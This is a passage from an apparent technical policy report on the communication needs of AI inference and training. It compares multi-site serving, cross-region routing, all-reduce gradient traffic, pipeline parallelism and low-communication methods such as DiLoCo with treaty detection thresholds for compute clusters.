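|---|---|---|---|
| 96 H20s in one place | 2.11 | 4.44 s | 9.73 s |
| All prefill on the H200s | 2.45 | 1.74 s | 3.51 s |
| Only long prefills on the H200s | 3.24 | 2.22 s | 3.51 s |

Throughput was 54% higher than with the single cluster, and the remote cluster sent only 13 Gbit/s on average. That is about 3 Gbit/s for each eight-GPU server, while the servers in the local cluster had 800 Gbit/s links.

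Much of the gain comes from the H200s, which are faster and more expensive than the H20s they replace. At equal cost, the improvement is about 15%, according to the paper. The researchers also calculated the results with a mathematical model, using measurements of each phase. The model assumes a steady stream of requests, although real traffic comes in bursts, as the researchers warn. The bandwidth estimate still leaves a wide margin, since the average load was 13% of the link's capacity. An operator with hybrid-attention models can probably put the two phases in different data centers if nothing caps the bandwidth between them. Under a strict cap, the operator could run both phases in one group again.

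Caches have continued to shrink. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a September report by DeepSeek, describes a model whose main cache takes up only 890 bytes per token. The model also keeps a small, fixed-size cache for the most recent text. For 32,000 tokens, the main cache is 28 MB, which a 1 Gbit/s line can carry in about a quarter of a second. Sending Llama 3.1 405B's cache for the same text over that line would take more than two minutes.

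### Instances and training clusters

The same model shows how small an instance can now be. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights, plus a lookup table of 196 billion values. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) runs it on eight accelerators and keeps the table in the server's ordinary memory. DeepSeek reports that, with inputs of up to a million tokens, the model matches leading closed models on most standard agent tests, though not on the hardest scientific ones.

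One instance of a large open model therefore takes from eight GPUs in a single server to a few dozen when prefill and decode run separately. DeepSeek's units are at the upper end of the published range, with 352 GPUs in 2024 and 176 in 2025 for one prefill group and one decode group combined.

Training clusters are usually much larger. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies such as Google, Meta and xAI had built training clusters with tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A cluster of 100,000 could hold almost 1,800 copies of the 56-GPU system from *ISER-MoE*. The gap is narrower for models that take less compute to train. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about six times as many GPUs as it first used for one prefill group and one decode group combined.

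These figures come from open models, and the leading closed models may be larger. But even a model with ten trillion weights would need only 5,000 GB at 4 bits per weight, which fits in the memory of 36 H200s. For the 56-GPU system to reach Koopmanschap and Barten's detection threshold of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, each GPU would have to equal nearly 180 H100s.

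## What it costs to spread serving across sites

If each instance of a model fits on a few servers, an operator could spread its instances across a hundred towns. Users would still get answers, but some would wait longer, and the operator would need more buildings and probably more chips. These drawbacks determine how much a country would give up by running its AI services at many small sites under a treaty that breaks up large clusters.

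### Distance

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second. If a user is 6,000 km from the server, roughly the distance from New York to Paris, the round trip takes

2 × 6,000 km / 200,000 km/s = 0.06 s, or 60 milliseconds

Real cables do not run straight, and network equipment adds some delay. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) puts the delay between cloud regions at up to 200 ms. A region is a group of data centers that a cloud provider offers as one location. Delays within Europe are shorter, at 5 to 29 ms between Zurich and six other regions, according to AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland*.

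Whether users notice the added delay depends on how long the model itself takes. Xia and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, takes about 300 ms on a modest GPU to produce the first token of its answer to a 512-token prompt. In Moonshot's two-cluster case study, with inputs of about 27,000 tokens, the first token took 2.2 seconds on average. Whole responses took one customer an average of 10.5 seconds over 156,579 requests, according to *Sudden Spike in 429 Errors with Gemini 2.5 via Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum.

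| | Time | Increase from 60 ms | Increase from 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, short prompt, small model | 0.3 s | 20% | 67% |
| First token, long prompts, Moonshot case study | 2.2 s | 2.7% | 9% |
| Average response, Gemini 2.5 | 10.5 s | 0.6% | 1.9% |

The forum post concerns an older model and a customer who was having problems with the service, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale. Still, it is clear enough that distance can noticeably delay the start of a short answer but hardly affects the time to finish a long one.

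The distance delays each answer once, not once per token, because decode runs entirely inside the instance and the tokens then stream out one after another. Opening a new encrypted connection typically takes two more round trips, but software can keep the connection open for later requests. If the instance itself were split over the same distance, each exchange between its chips would take at least 30 ms. DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 100 exchanges per token, so the 700-token summary of the contract would take at least 35 minutes.

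If distance adds 60 ms to each request, an agent that makes 200 requests in a row takes 12 seconds longer. If each request takes 5 seconds to process, the job would take about 17 minutes even without that delay.

Language models are easier to serve from far away than ordinary websites. A web page or a search query often takes only tens of milliseconds to process, as Xia and colleagues point out, so sending the request to another continent could multiply the total time. Operators of these services therefore handle requests in the region closest to the user.

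### Uneven demand

Requests do not arrive at a steady rate, so an operator needs more instances than the average load would keep busy. Queueing theory has a rule of thumb for how many more. If the average load is R busy instances, the operator needs about

n = R + β√R

where β is a safety factor. The extra term grows only with the square root of the load because random ups and downs partly cancel out when many users share the same instances. With a safety factor of 1, about 22% of requests have to wait for a free instance, according to Technion's *QED (QD, ED) Queues*, a set of lecture notes on service engineering.

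An average load of 100 busy instances requires 100 + √100 = 110 instances. Suppose the operator divides the same users among ten sites that cannot share requests. Each site has a load of 10 and needs 10 + √10, or about 13.2 instances, for a total of about 132. The operator therefore pays for 20% more instances. In the same theory, the average wait for a request that has to wait is the time one answer takes divided by the number of spare instances, n − R. If answers take 10 seconds, that wait is 1 second in the shared pool and about 3 seconds at the separate sites.

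*Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) explains that separate queues waste capacity because a server can be idle in one place while jobs wait in another. Rerouting removes most of this waste. If a full site can forward new requests to a site with a free instance, the ten sites behave almost like one pool, and the number of instances they need falls back toward 110. Forwarding takes little bandwidth. Even at 1 Mbit/s, the 20,000-token contract would reach another site in about a third of a second.

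Without rerouting, the penalty grows as the sites get smaller. With 100 sites and enough load at each to keep one instance busy, the rule gives two instances per site, or 200 in total. The rule is only approximate for such small numbers. According to the exact result in the Technion notes, a third of the requests would have to wait in this case.

These figures overstate the problem for language models, because they assume that an instance answers one request at a time. Real instances process many requests together in a batch. If each handles 100, the same load is 10,000 simultaneous requests, and the rule applies to places in a batch instead of whole instances. One pool then needs 10,100 places, ten separate pools need about 10,320, and 100 pools need 11,000. Splitting into ten pools therefore requires about 2% more capacity than using one, and splitting into 100 requires about 9% more.

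The rule also assumes that users act independently, but many become active at once when a whole continent starts work at nine in the morning, and larger batches don't smooth out that peak. In a sample of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, Xia and colleagues found that the load in individual regions varied over the day by factors of 2.9 to 32.6, while the combined load of five regions varied by a factor of only 1.29. An operator who bought enough capacity for the combined peak would pay 40.5% less than one who equipped every region for its own peak. The sample is small, which probably exaggerates the swings in regions with few users.

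Operators could also rent extra machines for the busy hours, but this is expensive. Xia and colleagues report that Amazon charges $98.32 an hour for a server with eight H100s on demand and $37.56 with a three-year commitment. Even if an operator could predict demand perfectly and add machines instantly, renting on demand would cost 2.2 times as much as reserving enough machines for the combined peak.

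### A load balancer that works across continents

Xia and colleagues built SkyLB, also known as SkyWalker, to capture these savings. It runs a load balancer in every region, a program that assigns each incoming request to an instance. A request first goes to the nearest balancer, which gives it to a local instance if one is free. If all the local instances are full, the balancer forwards the request to another region, whose balancer chooses the instance.

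Two simpler designs would have worked less well. With a single global balancer, many requests would have to cross an ocean to reach it and perhaps another to reach an instance. If every regional balancer chose among all instances worldwide, the balancers would have to check thousands of machines constantly and might all send work to the same machine.

The balancer also has to detect when an instance is full, which is difficult because nobody can tell in advance how long an answer will be. On the test hardware, one instance could hold 20 to 50 requests, depending on their length. SkyLB therefore checks each instance regularly instead of using a fixed limit, and sends it more requests only if none are still waiting to join the batch.

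Xia and colleagues tested SkyLB with up to 12 instances in the United States, Europe and Asia, each running Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. The workloads were real chatbot conversations and math problems for which the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. In the conversation tests, SkyLB handled 1.12 to 1.2 times as many requests as systems with a single balancer, and 1.43 to 1.62 times as many as a general-purpose product from Google. But when all the math problems had the same structure, a simple rule that sent every request about one problem to the same instance did 2% better than SkyLB.

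A separate test simulated working hours in the United States, with 120 users there and 40 each in Europe and Asia. With the same number of instances, SkyLB processed 7% to 18% more than a system in which each region served only its own requests. Nine instances with SkyLB matched 12 without it, a 25% saving.

The percentages depend on how uneven the demand is, and Xia and colleagues chose this pattern for the test. They also used a small model on a dozen GPUs, so the results are weak evidence of what a large service would save. The experiment does show that instances on three continents can share their load while exchanging only requests, answers and short status messages.

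### Moving a conversation

When a conversation is rerouted to another site, its KV cache stays behind, so the new site would have to repeat the 4-second prefill to answer the follow-up question about the contract. Under a limit of 1 Mbit/s, fetching the cache instead would take about 22 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, and nearly two and a half minutes even for the much smaller main cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

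Prices give an idea of how much it costs to lose a cache. For the GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, input already in the cache costs 10% of the normal rate and input written to the cache costs 125%, according to AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*. If a conversation moved to a site without its cache, its history would therefore cost 12.5 times as much to process. Amazon also warns that cross-region routing may cause more cache writes when demand is high.

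Losing the cache matters more for agents. In the DeepSeek-V4-Pro tests, the cache covered 95% of the input, and without it the instances would have had to process 20 times as many tokens in prefill. So an operator would want to keep an agent at one site for as long as it is working.

Most reusable text is shared between requests from the same user. Xia and colleagues found that the overlap in opening text was 2.5 to 7.6 times greater between requests from the same user than between requests from different users, and that requests from different regions had only 2.5% in common. An operator who normally sends each user to the same region therefore loses little cache reuse by having many regions. SkyLB also records which text it has sent where, so that it can match new requests to existing caches. In the conversation tests, SkyLB reused 37% to 47% of the input from a cache, compared with 11%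 to 17% for a balancer that sent requests to each instance in turn.

Caches also expire. On Bedrock they last five minutes or an hour with most recent Claude models, and at least 30 minutes with GPT-5.6. A user who returns the next morning can go to any site, because the old site would probably have to repeat the prefill too.

### Staff, security and other fixed costs

Some costs come with every site, however few chips it holds. Suppose each site needs one guard and one technician on duty at all times. Covering both posts for 168 hours a week takes 8.4 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. At an assumed $100,000 per person per year, this staffing would cost $840,000 a year. By comparison, an eight-H100 server costs about $329,000 a year at the reserved price above.

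| Servers at the site | H100s | Staff cost per server per year | As a share of the server's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $840,000 | 255% |
| 20 | 160 | $42,000 | 13% |
| 100 | 800 | $8,400 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | $840 | 0.3% |

Fully staffing a site for one server makes no economic sense, but a site with a hundred servers already gets most of the savings from sharing staff. In practice, larger sites would need more staff, and small ones could manage with fewer, for example by renting space in a data center whose guards and technicians also look after other customers' machines.

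Each site also needs a power connection, cooling, backup power and spare parts. A hundred servers of this type draw about a megawatt, not counting cooling. One large site can keep a few spare servers for all its instances, but an isolated site needs its own spare or has to send its users' requests to another site when a server fails.

Unless anyone can download the model, using more sites also makes it harder to protect, since every site holds a complete copy of the weights and a thief needs only one. If each site had a 0.1% chance of a successful theft in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing the model would be 0.1% with one site and about 9.5% with 100. For a company whose main asset is a secret model, this added risk could matter more than the guards' wages.

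A site that offers all of an operator's models needs at least one instance of each. Ten models at 100 sites would take at least 1,000 instances, even if few people used some of the models. Providers avoid this by offering some models only in some regions. When Gemini 3 Pro was in preview, Google Cloud listed ten European regions for Google's own models and two for models from partners such as Anthropic.

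### What commercial services do

Large providers already route requests between distant regions. *HACO* (Li and Du, 2026), a study of how to make AI agents more reliable, compiles the public documentation of six services, and the providers' pages confirm the main points.

Amazon first rerouted requests only within one part of the world, such as the United States or Europe. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cross-region inference* (2024) says that customers who allowed rerouting could get up to twice their normal limits when traffic surged. Xia and colleagues saw this limit to one part of the world as a missed opportunity, because regions on the same continent tend to be busy at the same hours. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes the worldwide routing that followed in September 2025. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*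 says customers can now send requests for worldwide routing from more than 20 regions. Amazon's guide for Swiss customers reproduces a log entry from October 2025 in which a request made in Zurich ran in Spain.

| Service | Widest area in which a request may run | Narrower choices |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Commercial regions worldwide | One geography, such as the US or the EU |
| Microsoft Foundry | Any Azure region that has the model | The US, the EU or a single region |
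| Google Vertex AI | Worldwide | A single region |
| Anthropic's own service | Any available geography | The US |
| Fireworks AI | Worldwide | The US, Europe, Asia-Pacific or a single region |

Li and Du also describe Cloudflare, which runs models on GPUs across its global network without specifying where a given request goes, and OpenAI, which lets developers choose a region for each project. OpenAI offers a similar choice for ChatGPT and can keep inference within Europe, the United States or the United Arab Emirates, although the UAE option supports only GPT-5.2.

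Users often cannot tell where an answer was computed. Google Cloud tells customers that they can neither control nor know which region handles a request to its worldwide service, but Amazon records the region in the customer's logs.

Worldwide routing is usually cheaper for customers. Amazon charges about 10% less for it than for routing within one geography. Anthropic charges 1.1 times the standard price for requests that must stay in the United States, according to its *Data residency*. These prices may not reflect providers' costs, because a provider may charge more to customers who are legally required to keep data in one place. But they fit the argument about pooling, and Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* mentions the cost of dedicated regional infrastructure as a possible reason for higher regional prices.

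The providers also acknowledge drawbacks. Google Cloud notes that worldwide routing can sometimes be slower. Microsoft warns that response times may vary more for customers with heavy traffic, and that an outage in a customer's primary region still affects all traffic that goes there first. For non-urgent work, Microsoft offers a worldwide batch service at half the price, with a target turnaround of 24 hours. With a whole day available, a 200 ms delay doesn't matter, and the provider can wait for quiet hours.

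### Why operators still build large sites

This does not mean that operators serve users from hundreds of small sites. A cloud region can contain many buildings, and the routing documentation does not include the number of instances in each one. Xia and colleagues write that OpenAI has tens of thousands of GPUs in its data centers and cite similar deployments by ByteDance and xAI.

Operators put many instances in one place so that they can share guards, technicians, spare parts and a power connection, not because the instances need to communicate with each other. Having the chips together also lets the operator give more of them to whichever model is popular that day, or move them between prefill and decode. If the site also has the network for training, the same chips can switch between training and serving. A very large site may therefore be doing only inference, so size alone is an unreliable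 sign of training.

There are also good reasons to use more than one site. Xia and colleagues mention shorter delays for users and less exposure to regional GPU shortages. Local problems can also disrupt a service, and Li and Du give the examples of damaged submarine cables in the Red Sea and an overheating incident at Microsoft's West Europe region. Some customers have to keep their data in a particular country.

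The cheapest arrangement for a commercial operator depends on the balance of these considerations, but using more sites need not be much more expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten's detection threshold is roughly 10,000 H100s. Splitting a site of that size into 12 sites of about 830 H100s, each with the two posts assumed above, would raise the cost of guards and technicians from 0.2% to about 2.5% of the servers' rental price. With batches of 100 requests per instance, the extra capacity for random peaks would be around 1% to 2%, even without rerouting. Buildings, power connections and protection of the weights would add to the cost, and for a secret model, protecting the weights could add the most.

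## Why training ties its accelerators together

Serving a model doesn't change its weights, so instances in a hundred towns can run independently. In training, every batch changes the weights, so copies of a model that see different data end up with different weights.

Suppose two copies of a model with a single weight each train on half the data. The weight starts at 0 in both, and its best value is 2 for copy A's data and 6 for copy B's. If the copies average their gradients at every step, both move toward 4, the best value for all the data. If they train separately, A ends up near 2 and B near 6, and the operator has two different models, each trained on only half the data.

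In this simple case, the operator could average the two weights at the end and still get 4. In a neural network, though, the best value of one weight depends on all the others. Two copies that have drifted far apart may do the same task with different weights, and their average can be worse than either copy. Low-communication training lets copies drift for a limited time before combining them, but the standard method combines their gradients at every step.

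### One step of a large run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the Llama 3 family, gives enough detail to follow a single training step. For most of the 405B model's training, Meta used 16,384 H100s in 128 groups of 128, with each group holding one copy of the model. In each step, every copy processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens, for a total batch of 16.8 million tokens.

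Training takes about six operations per weight and token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Each GPU averaged 400 trillion operations per second, so one step took

(16.8 million tokens × 405 billion weights × 6) / (16,384 GPUs × 400 trillion per second) ≈ 6.2 seconds

The copies of the model exchange no data during the forward pass. The backward pass starts at the last layer, and as soon as a layer's gradient is ready, the copies can begin to combine it while they compute the next one. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* explains that this overlap can hide the exchange completely, as long as the exchange takes less time than the computation. But the first layer's gradient is computed last, and the next forward pass needs that layer's new weights to start. Lecture slides from Stanford's CS348K course (2021) therefore put a barrier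 before and after the exchange. A barrier is a point in the program that no machine passes until all the others have reached it.

Because of these barriers, one slow GPU can hold up thousands of others, and a single failure may force Meta to restart the whole job. Over 54 days, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training because it saved its progress often and restarted the job automatically. The GPUs also stop and start together, which can make a data center's power draw jump by tens of megawatts. By contrast, when an instance serving users fails, only the requests it was handling are lost.

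### Adding up the gradients

The copies combine their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, in which each copy contributes a list of numbers and ends up with the sum of all the lists. The simplest way to do this is to send all the gradients to one central server, which adds them up and sends back the result. Each copy of Llama would then send 810 GB and receive 810 GB per step, but the server would have to take in 128 times as much, about 104 terabytes.

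A ring avoids this bottleneck. With N copies, each one cuts its gradient into N parts. In the first round, every copy sends one part to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers to it and passes the result on in the next round. After N − 1 rounds, each copy holds the finished sum of one part. The copies then need another N − 1 rounds to pass the finished parts around. Each round moves 1/N of the gradient, so the total that each copy sends, and also receives, is

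2 × (N − 1)/N × size of the gradient

For 128 copies of Llama, this comes to about 1.6 terabytes per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that no arrangement of messages between the chips can reduce this total. For each number in the gradient, at least N − 1 messages must pass before any copy has the complete sum, and the other N − 1 copies must then each receive at least one more. Network switches that do the adding themselves can roughly halve the chips' share of this traffic.

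The formula also shows that adding copies does not reduce the traffic per copy. That traffic rises from the size of one gradient with two copies to almost twice that with 128, and then stays about the same.

### Why bigger batches and longer runs are not enough

The size of each gradient exchange depends on the number of weights, not on how many tokens the copies have just processed. An operator with slow links could therefore give each copy more tokens per step and exchange gradients less often.

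If each group of 128 H100s had only a 1 Gbit/s line, sending 810 GB would take 108 minutes. To keep the GPUs busy for that long, the batch would have to grow about a thousandfold, to 17.5 billion tokens. Llama 3's training text, about 15 trillion tokens, would then last fewer than 900 steps, compared with roughly 900,000 at Meta's batch size.

That is far too few. A gradient estimates the best direction to change the weights, and more data makes the estimate more precise. But the direction is only valid close to the current weights, so even a perfect gradient does not allow a large step. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, adding tokens to each batch helps very little.

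*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses a rule in which the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training data, and estimates 1.1 billion tokens for a future run on 2,000 trillion tokens. The same rule gives about 95 million for Llama's 15 trillion, which is nearly six times Meta's batch but still 180 times too small for the 1 Gbit/s line. The rule is extrapolated from smaller experiments, but it would have to underestimate the critical batch size by about that factor for this plan to work.

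Meta had a mild form of the same problem. When it went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, it kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so the share for each copy of the model fell from 32 sequences to 16. The speed per GPU dropped from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second.

A developer could also avoid the exchange by training on a single group of 128 GPUs, but the run would take too long. At Meta's speed, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 16,384 GPUs about 64 days and would take one group more than 22 years. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a developer who starts later can overtake one who started early. Finishing the Llama run in nine months would take about 30 groups, which would have to exchange gradients.

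The nine-month limit is economic, and Epoch AI estimates a range of 6 to 14 months. If a treaty slowed progress in chips and algorithms, a violator would lose less by training for longer. Even so, a three-year run would need seven or eight linked groups.

Better networks don't entirely remove the problem, because each batch has to wait for the one before it and each layer for the layer below. In a 2024 model by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, a three-month training run above 10^28 FLOP starts to waste a significant share of its chips' time, even inside a data center. At about 10^31 FLOP, the delays alone make such a run impossible with 2024 technology.

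### The traffic of one group, in training and in serving

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 1.5 million times as much traffic crosses the boundary of a 128-GPU group during training as during inference. The calculation uses Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model whose published details make it a good worked example.

For training, the calculation assumes that each group sends its gradient once per step and receives the average once. It puts the gradient at 812 GB, slightly above the 810 GB used so far:

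812 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction

For inference, it starts from Meta's test on 16 GPUs, which processed 5,000 input tokens per second, and assumes that 128 GPUs would process eight times as many. At 17 bits per token, the group receives

40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits / 8 ≈ 85 KB/s

The ratio between the two is so large because a group has to exchange far more data per token in training than in inference. In training, it exchanges 812 GB for every 131,000 tokens, or 6.2 MB per token. In inference, it exchanges only the token itself, which is about 2 bytes. Training therefore requires 2.9 million times as much data per token, but only 1.5 million times as much per second, because a group processes about half as many tokens per second in training.

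Every assumption moves the result, some of them by a lot:

| Assumption | A different case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per gradient entry, sent once and received once | Sums at four bytes, as in Meta's run, followed by new weights at two bytes | about 4.6 million |
| 131,000 tokens per group and step | Twice as many, as when Meta used 8,192 GPUs | about 830,000 |
| Gradients cross at full size in every step | Low-communication training | far lower |
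| 17 bits per token | Compression to 1 bit per token | about 26 million |
| The group only reads input | The group only writes output, at 1,000 tokens/s per 16 GPUs | about 7.7 million |
| Text only | A 1 MB photo with every 20,000-token contract | about 63,000 |
| Same speed per chip with 128 GPUs as with 16 | Twice the speed per chip | about 770,000 |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the extrapolation from 16 GPUs a major source of error, because there is little public data on large inference clusters. More recent systems are faster. At the prefill speed LMSYS measured for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, a group of 128 would receive about 1.8 MB/s, 21 times the estimate for Llama. Much of the difference comes from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, which also speeds up training.

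Larger batches are a more lasting reason for the ratio to fall. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. If its 2,048 GPUs had worked as 16 groups of 128, each group would have processed 3.9 million tokens per step and exchanged a gradient of 1,342 GB, or about 340 KB per token. The ratio of data exchanged to token size would then have been 160,000, compared with 2.9 million for Llama.

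Photos and video could narrow the gap further, so a service that handles many of them would need its own calculation. For text, the gap stays wide in all of these cases with ordinary data-parallel training. This conclusion depends most on the assumption that the groups exchange complete gradients at every step.

### Splitting the model by layers

With pipeline parallelism, the groups exchange token vectors instead of gradients. In training, each token's vector goes forward to the next group, and a correction of the same size comes back during the backward pass.

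For Llama 3.1 405B, with 16,384 values of 16 bits in each vector, the traffic compared with a 17-bit token is

(16,384 × 16 bits × 2) / 17 bits ≈ 31,000

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more cautious estimate of the gap, "at least 1,000x". The caution is reasonable because a developer trying to get around a bandwidth limit could choose a model with narrower vectors and compress them. Vectors also grow more slowly than models, so a much larger model would need only a little more bandwidth at each boundary.

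This comparison assumes that a group handles the same number of tokens per second in both kinds of work, which is roughly true only for an enormous model. An example would be a model 128 times as deep as Llama, with a Llama-sized piece on each of 128 groups. At the training speed of Meta's run, about 21,000 tokens per second would pass through each group, and each boundary would carry about 690 MB/s in each direction, 1/190 of the gradient traffic in Meta's run.

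If the developer instead split Llama itself among the groups and trained it as fast as Meta did, all 2.7 million tokens per second would cross every boundary. Each boundary would carry about 89 GB/s in each direction, not much less than the 131 GB/s of gradients. Pipeline parallelism therefore saves the most bandwidth for models far larger than Llama, which also need far more computing power.

Pipelines also leave accelerators idle, because the last group must wait while the first one starts a batch, and the first must wait while the last one finishes it. Developers reduce the idle time by sending many small batches through in succession. With 128 groups and 2,048 small batches, the simplest schedule adds about 127 / 2,048, or 6%, to the working time. With only 128 small batches, the same schedule would nearly double the working time.

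### One cluster in several buildings

Meta arranged its GPUs so that the most demanding traffic travelled the shortest distance. Tensor parallelism, which exchanges data in every layer, stayed inside a server with eight GPUs. Data parallelism used the longest paths because exchanging gradients tolerates more delay. All the cluster's 24,000 GPUs were in one building, in eight blocks of 3,072. The network between blocks had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all the GPUs to communicate at full speed.

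The same approach works between buildings. Each site first adds up the gradients of its copies, then exchanges a single total with the other sites. If Meta had divided its 128 copies between two sites, each site would have sent about 810 GB per step. That is 131 GB/s, or about 1 Tbit/s, for each site's 8,192 GPUs, the same rate that a single group of 128 GPUs needs. According to Epoch AI, one pair of optical fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s each, so two channels would be enough.

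Distance is a smaller problem than bandwidth. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fiber, a tiny part of a six-second step. But tensor parallelism would not work over that distance, because it would incur the delay in every layer.

Leading developers already train across sites. *Multicluster training*, an online overview of such runs, describes how Google trained the first Gemini models on groups of 4,096 TPUs. Each group held a copy of the model, and the groups combined their gradients within and between data centers. OpenAI used several data centers to train GPT-4.5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that Gemini 1.5 was also trained across sites, but notes that the distances are not public. The distances may be short. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four buildings close together, perhaps on one campus.

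Companies have also linked sites that are farther apart. In May 2025, Nvidia tested the training of a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. Later that year, Microsoft connected its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Each site has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network for AI and more than 120,000 miles of new fiber across the United States within a year. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the network's sites as working on one job. Microsoft gives a maximum of 400 Tbit/s for its AI network, which could carry Llama's gradient in 16 milliseconds. That capacity is plausible, but Microsoft's accounts describe the network's design and are not measurements from a training run.

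Smaller companies can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in October the cloud provider WhiteFibre began selling two data centers 83 km apart as a single GPU cluster. They are connected by 12 strands of dark fiber, meaning cable already in the ground that no one else is using.

Epoch AI has worked out how far this could go. Its imagined run uses 10 gigawatts of power at 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A ring of fiber 4,800 km long joins the sites. About 3.7 million GPUs train a model with 72 trillion weights in 100 days, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and each batch takes just under 5 seconds. The sites have a quarter of a second to combine their gradients, so that training takes at most 5% longer even if nothing overlaps. With links of 6 Pbit/s (6 million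 Gbit/s), the exchange takes

(72 trillion weights × 16 bits) / 6 Pbit/s + 24 ms of travel time ≈ 0.22 seconds

Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch AI puts the cost of the whole network at about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion that the data centers would cost without their chips. Epoch AI calculated this rather than testing it, and the calculation leaves out the engineering work of synchronizing 23 sites. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses, which are simpler and more reliable, until they can't get enough power in one place.

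A treaty therefore has to define "one cluster" as all the chips connected by a fast network, even when they are in different buildings or states. An inspector who checked each building separately against a limit on computing power could miss a training run that exceeds the limit.

Training across a few company sites is still hard to hide. The smallest site in Epoch AI's plan would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 GPUs, far above Koopmanschap and Barten's detection threshold. The sites also need dedicated fiber, because a 10 Gbit/s business internet line could exchange in one second the gradients of a model with only 560 million weights. Epoch AI briefly considers spreading a run over more than 1,000 sites, and concludes that this would need different methods and bring little benefit, "except perhaps for concealing them".

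## Training that communicates less, and training that is mostly inference

Training needs fast links because the copies of a model exchange gradients after every batch. Developers have found two ways to reduce this dependence. Low-communication training lets the copies work separately and combine their results only rarely. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, can use most of its computing power for inference, which scattered sites can do. Both weaken the claim that frontier training needs one tightly linked cluster, but by different amounts.

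### Inner steps and outer steps

Most low-communication training builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each copy of the model starts from the same weights and trains on its own share of the data for a number of steps without contacting the others. These are the inner steps. The M copies then take one outer step together, in which they average the changes they have made:

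average change = (change in copy 1 + change in copy 2 + … + change in copy M) / M

In the simplest version, every copy adds this average to the starting weights and begins the next round from there. DiLoCo also uses momentum, so each outer step continues partly in the direction of the earlier ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum greatly improves the model compared with plain averaging.

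In the example of the two copies with a single weight, the best values for their separate data are 2 and 6. If both start at 0 and each moves a quarter of the way to its own best value, they reach 0.5 and 1.5. The average change is 1, which is a quarter of the way to 4, the best value for all the data. Both copies then restart from 1, so they never drift as far apart as they would if they trained separately to the end.

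Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo worked with up to 500 inner steps per outer step, with a small drop in performance. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, each group of 128 GPUs had to send 131 GB/s. With 500 inner steps, the average would fall to about 260 MB/s, or 2.1 Gbit/s.

Each copy still has to send a full-sized update at the end of a round, so the data is sent in bursts well above the average rate. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo splits the weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. The chips keep training while a fragment is being sent.

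### Making each update smaller

Copies can also compress what they send, for example by using fewer bits per number. Douillard and colleagues tested this on a model with 2 billion weights. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and going to 1 bit raised it by 83%.

With 4-bit updates and 500 inner steps, a group in the Llama example would send about 66 MB/s. That is still around 770 times the estimated traffic of the same group doing inference, compared with 1.5 million times for ordinary training. This estimate depends on both techniques working for a model of this size with 128 copies, which is far beyond the tests described here.

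Another way is to send only the largest changes. Each copy stores the rest and adds them to its next update, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets through. Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, combined this with very short numbers. From every 4,096 values, each participant sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending every value at 32 bits, the saving is

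(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Covenant-72B trained successfully with 2-bit values, although 2 bits failed in Google's test. The stored remainders probably explain part of the difference.

### A few large sites

Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, also lets copies of the model train without keeping pace with each other. It divides the chips into "learners", each of which trains its own copy. A separate program collects fragments from the learners, combines them and sends back the result. The program doesn't have to wait for every learner, and if one fails, the others keep training. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data.

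Douillard and colleagues calculated how much bandwidth a model with 5 billion weights would need across eight data centers if the chips are to spend 95% of their time computing:

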